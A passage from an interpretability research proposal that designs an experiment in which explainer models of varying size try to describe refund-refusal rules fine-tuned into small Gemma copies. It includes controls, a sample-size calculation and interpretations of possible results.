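| It depends on the subject's activations | For the claim that the explainer read the network | By naming the right distinction because it is a common one |
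| It concerns something that affects behaviour | For the claim that it explains behaviour | By naming something that networks usually use |
| A third party can apply it | Always | By prompting a strong reader to fill in what is missing |

A reader who can only guess will get ten independent pairs right about once in 1,000 attempts, so enough pairs rule out lucky guessing. More pairs of the same kind won't reveal errors in the description that such pairs don't test, but pairs from neighbouring features can, because they may involve differences nobody thought to test.

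Dependence on the activation concerns where a description came from. A person who correctly guessed "refund requests made more than 30 days after purchase" without looking at the network would still have articulated its distinction, but the guess wouldn't show that they could read another distinction from the network. Detecting this kind of luck requires testing many distinctions, including unusual ones, because an explainer that relies on common patterns will often get those wrong.

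If the description is meant for people, some of the third parties in the test have to be people. A model may be able to use a description containing words that seem irrelevant to people, as happened with the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found.

### Planting distinctions in pairs of models

No published experiment varies an explainer's size, family and access to the subject in a setting where the correct answer is known. The closest is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which compared explainers of different sizes and families on one 8-billion-parameter subject. But it took its reference descriptions from Neuronpedia, and many of those are wrong or vague. Planting known distinctions in the subject would avoid this problem.

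A researcher could start with two copies of Gemma 3 1B and fine-tune the first to refuse late refund requests and the second to refuse refund requests for gifts. The copies then treat four kinds of refund request as follows:

| Refund request | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Late, for a gift | Refuses | Refuses |
| Late, not for a gift | Refuses | Approves |
| Prompt, for a gift | Approves | Refuses |
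| Prompt, not for a gift | Approves | Approves |

The explainer must describe what one of the copies refuses. It receives material from ten messages, all late requests for gifts, so both copies refuse all ten. A scorer then uses the description to predict which message in a pair the copy will refuse.

A text pair contrasts a late request for a gift with an on-time request for something else. Both copies refuse the first message, so the description "late refund requests for gifts" is enough for the scorer to get the pair right, while "refund requests" forces it to guess. A twin pair contrasts a late request that isn't for a gift with an on-time request that is. The copies disagree on these, so the description must identify which rule this copy follows. An explainer that has only the text receives the same ten messages for both copies. Any answer that is right for one copy is wrong for the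 other, so its average score on twin pairs will be 50%, however capable it is.

Each explainer would work under four conditions. In the first, it receives the ten messages and the fact that the copy refuses them. In the second, it receives only the copy's activations on those messages, and in the third, both. The fourth is a control with shuffled activations, in which the explainer receives the messages together with activations from another copy of Gemma that has read the same messages but learned an unrelated distinction. Activations from different messages would be a weaker control, because they would contradict the text, and that mismatch alone could lower the score.

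The explainers could be Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 32 billion. With four kinds of access, that makes 24 conditions. Every explainer would start from its original public version, so none would have learned the planted rules. All would train on the same activations, taken from copies that are not used in the test and have other types of rule, because training on the test copies could create the kind of blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found. Explainers with different dimensions from the subject would need a fitted map. Each explainer should be trained several times, since results may vary by chance between runs.

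The researcher has to check the planted rule before using it as the correct answer, because a copy trained to refuse late requests may have learned to look at order numbers instead. The researcher would test each copy on all four kinds of request, with varied wording, and score descriptions against what the copy does. To test whether the copy uses the direction that separates late requests from prompt ones, the researcher would delete that direction and see whether the refusals stop.

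A single scorer from a third model family would judge every description. It should get nearly every pair right when given the true rule, and about 50% right when given no description. If it fails either check, the pairs or the scorer needs replacing. A group of people would repeat the task on a sample of the descriptions.

### Why the experiment needs 356 pairs per condition

Suppose an explainer names the right rule for a share *s* of the copies and otherwise gives a description that leaves the scorer guessing. Its expected score on twin pairs is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, or (1 + *s*)/2. A score of 60% then means it names the rule for 20% of the copies, and a score of 70% means it does so for 40%. An experiment should be able to detect the difference between those two scores.

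For two independent groups of *n* pairs each, with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average of *p̄*, the standard formula is

*n* = [*z*_α √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *z*_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the first term is 1.96 × √0.455 ≈ 1.322 and the second is 0.842 × √0.45 ≈ 0.565. The square of their sum is about 3.56, and dividing by 0.1² gives 356.

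The pairs have to be independent, so 356 pairs about late refunds would not be enough. The description "refund requests" would leave the scorer guessing on all of them. If the results for pairs that share a description have a correlation of 0.5, ten such pairs provide only as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent ones. The safest plan is to use 356 different couples of rules, with one twin pair and one text pair for each. The researcher would pick at random which copy in each couple to test. If each copy can hold 20 unrelated rules, this takes 36 copies of the small model. The 24 conditions would then require 8,544 descriptions per training run.

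Using the same rules in every condition allows a paired comparison, which may need fewer pairs. Testing whether access to activations helps a large explainer 10 points more than it helps a small one takes about twice as many pairs per condition, because the researcher has to compare two differences.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Larger explainers do better on text pairs, but all stay near 50% on twin pairs | Larger explainers find patterns in text better, but none can state which distinction the copy makes |
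| Scores on twin pairs rise with size in both families when explainers have activations | Larger explainers are better at reading the smaller model |
| Those scores rise with size only among the Gemma explainers | Size helps only when the explainer is similar enough to the subject |
| The smallest Gemma explainer does best on twin pairs | Losses in translation outweigh the larger models' ability |
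| Explainers do better with both messages and activations than with activations alone | The text suggests possible rules, and the activation helps choose between them |
| Scores on twin pairs differ clearly from 50% with text alone or shuffled activations | Something in the set-up reveals which copy is under test |

Only the second pattern would clearly support the idea that a larger model can put into words what a smaller one computes. Even then, the researcher would have to check that the larger explainers didn't do better just because they had better maps. The third and fourth patterns could also reflect something particular to Gemma, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with a small Qwen model as the subject.

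In the first pattern, a linear probe can tell late requests from prompt ones in the activations, but no explainer mentions lateness. As a follow-up, the researcher could offer each explainer the two rules and ask it to choose. An explainer that chooses correctly has received the information but did not put it into words unprompted. If an explainer chooses at random, the information may have been lost when the activations were translated, or the explainer may never have learned to use it.

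### Whether planted distinctions are too easy

The main objection to this experiment is that planted distinctions may be easier to state than learned ones. Like the hand-built functions in *FIND*, a planted rule is sure to have a short description. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also make the rule unusually prominent, a problem that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes. High scores on planted rules would therefore be closer to an upper limit on how well explainers do with learned distinctions. Low scores would be more informative, since an explainer that can't state a simple planted rule is unlikely to do better with a messier learned one.

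Some changes to the design would weaken the objection. The researcher could mix the examples of each rule into a lot of ordinary training text, so that the rule isn't the only thing the copy learns. The researcher could also give some rules odd exceptions, such as refusing any request that mentions a birthday. If scores fall steeply as the shortest correct description gets longer, good results on simple rules are weak evidence about learned features.

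The experiment could also include features that the small model learned on its own. Scoring a description on near-miss pairs requires only a record of which messages activate the feature, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct description. The researcher could search for pairs of similar messages where only one activates the feature, and give them to the same scorer. Without a twin, it would be harder to tell whether the larger model had read the feature or guessed it, but the size of the gap in scores between planted and learned features would show how far to trust the results from the planted ones.

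Grading also has to be strict about detail. The rubric in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* separates exact statements of a planted fact from abstracted ones, such as "clothes" where the training was about shirts. An answer can earn the top grade of 5 with only a quarter of the facts exact, if it states more than three quarters of them at least in abstracted form. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know roughly what a model learned. But the abstracted version of the late-refund rule is "refund requests", and a scorer given only that would have to guess on every pair in the experiment.
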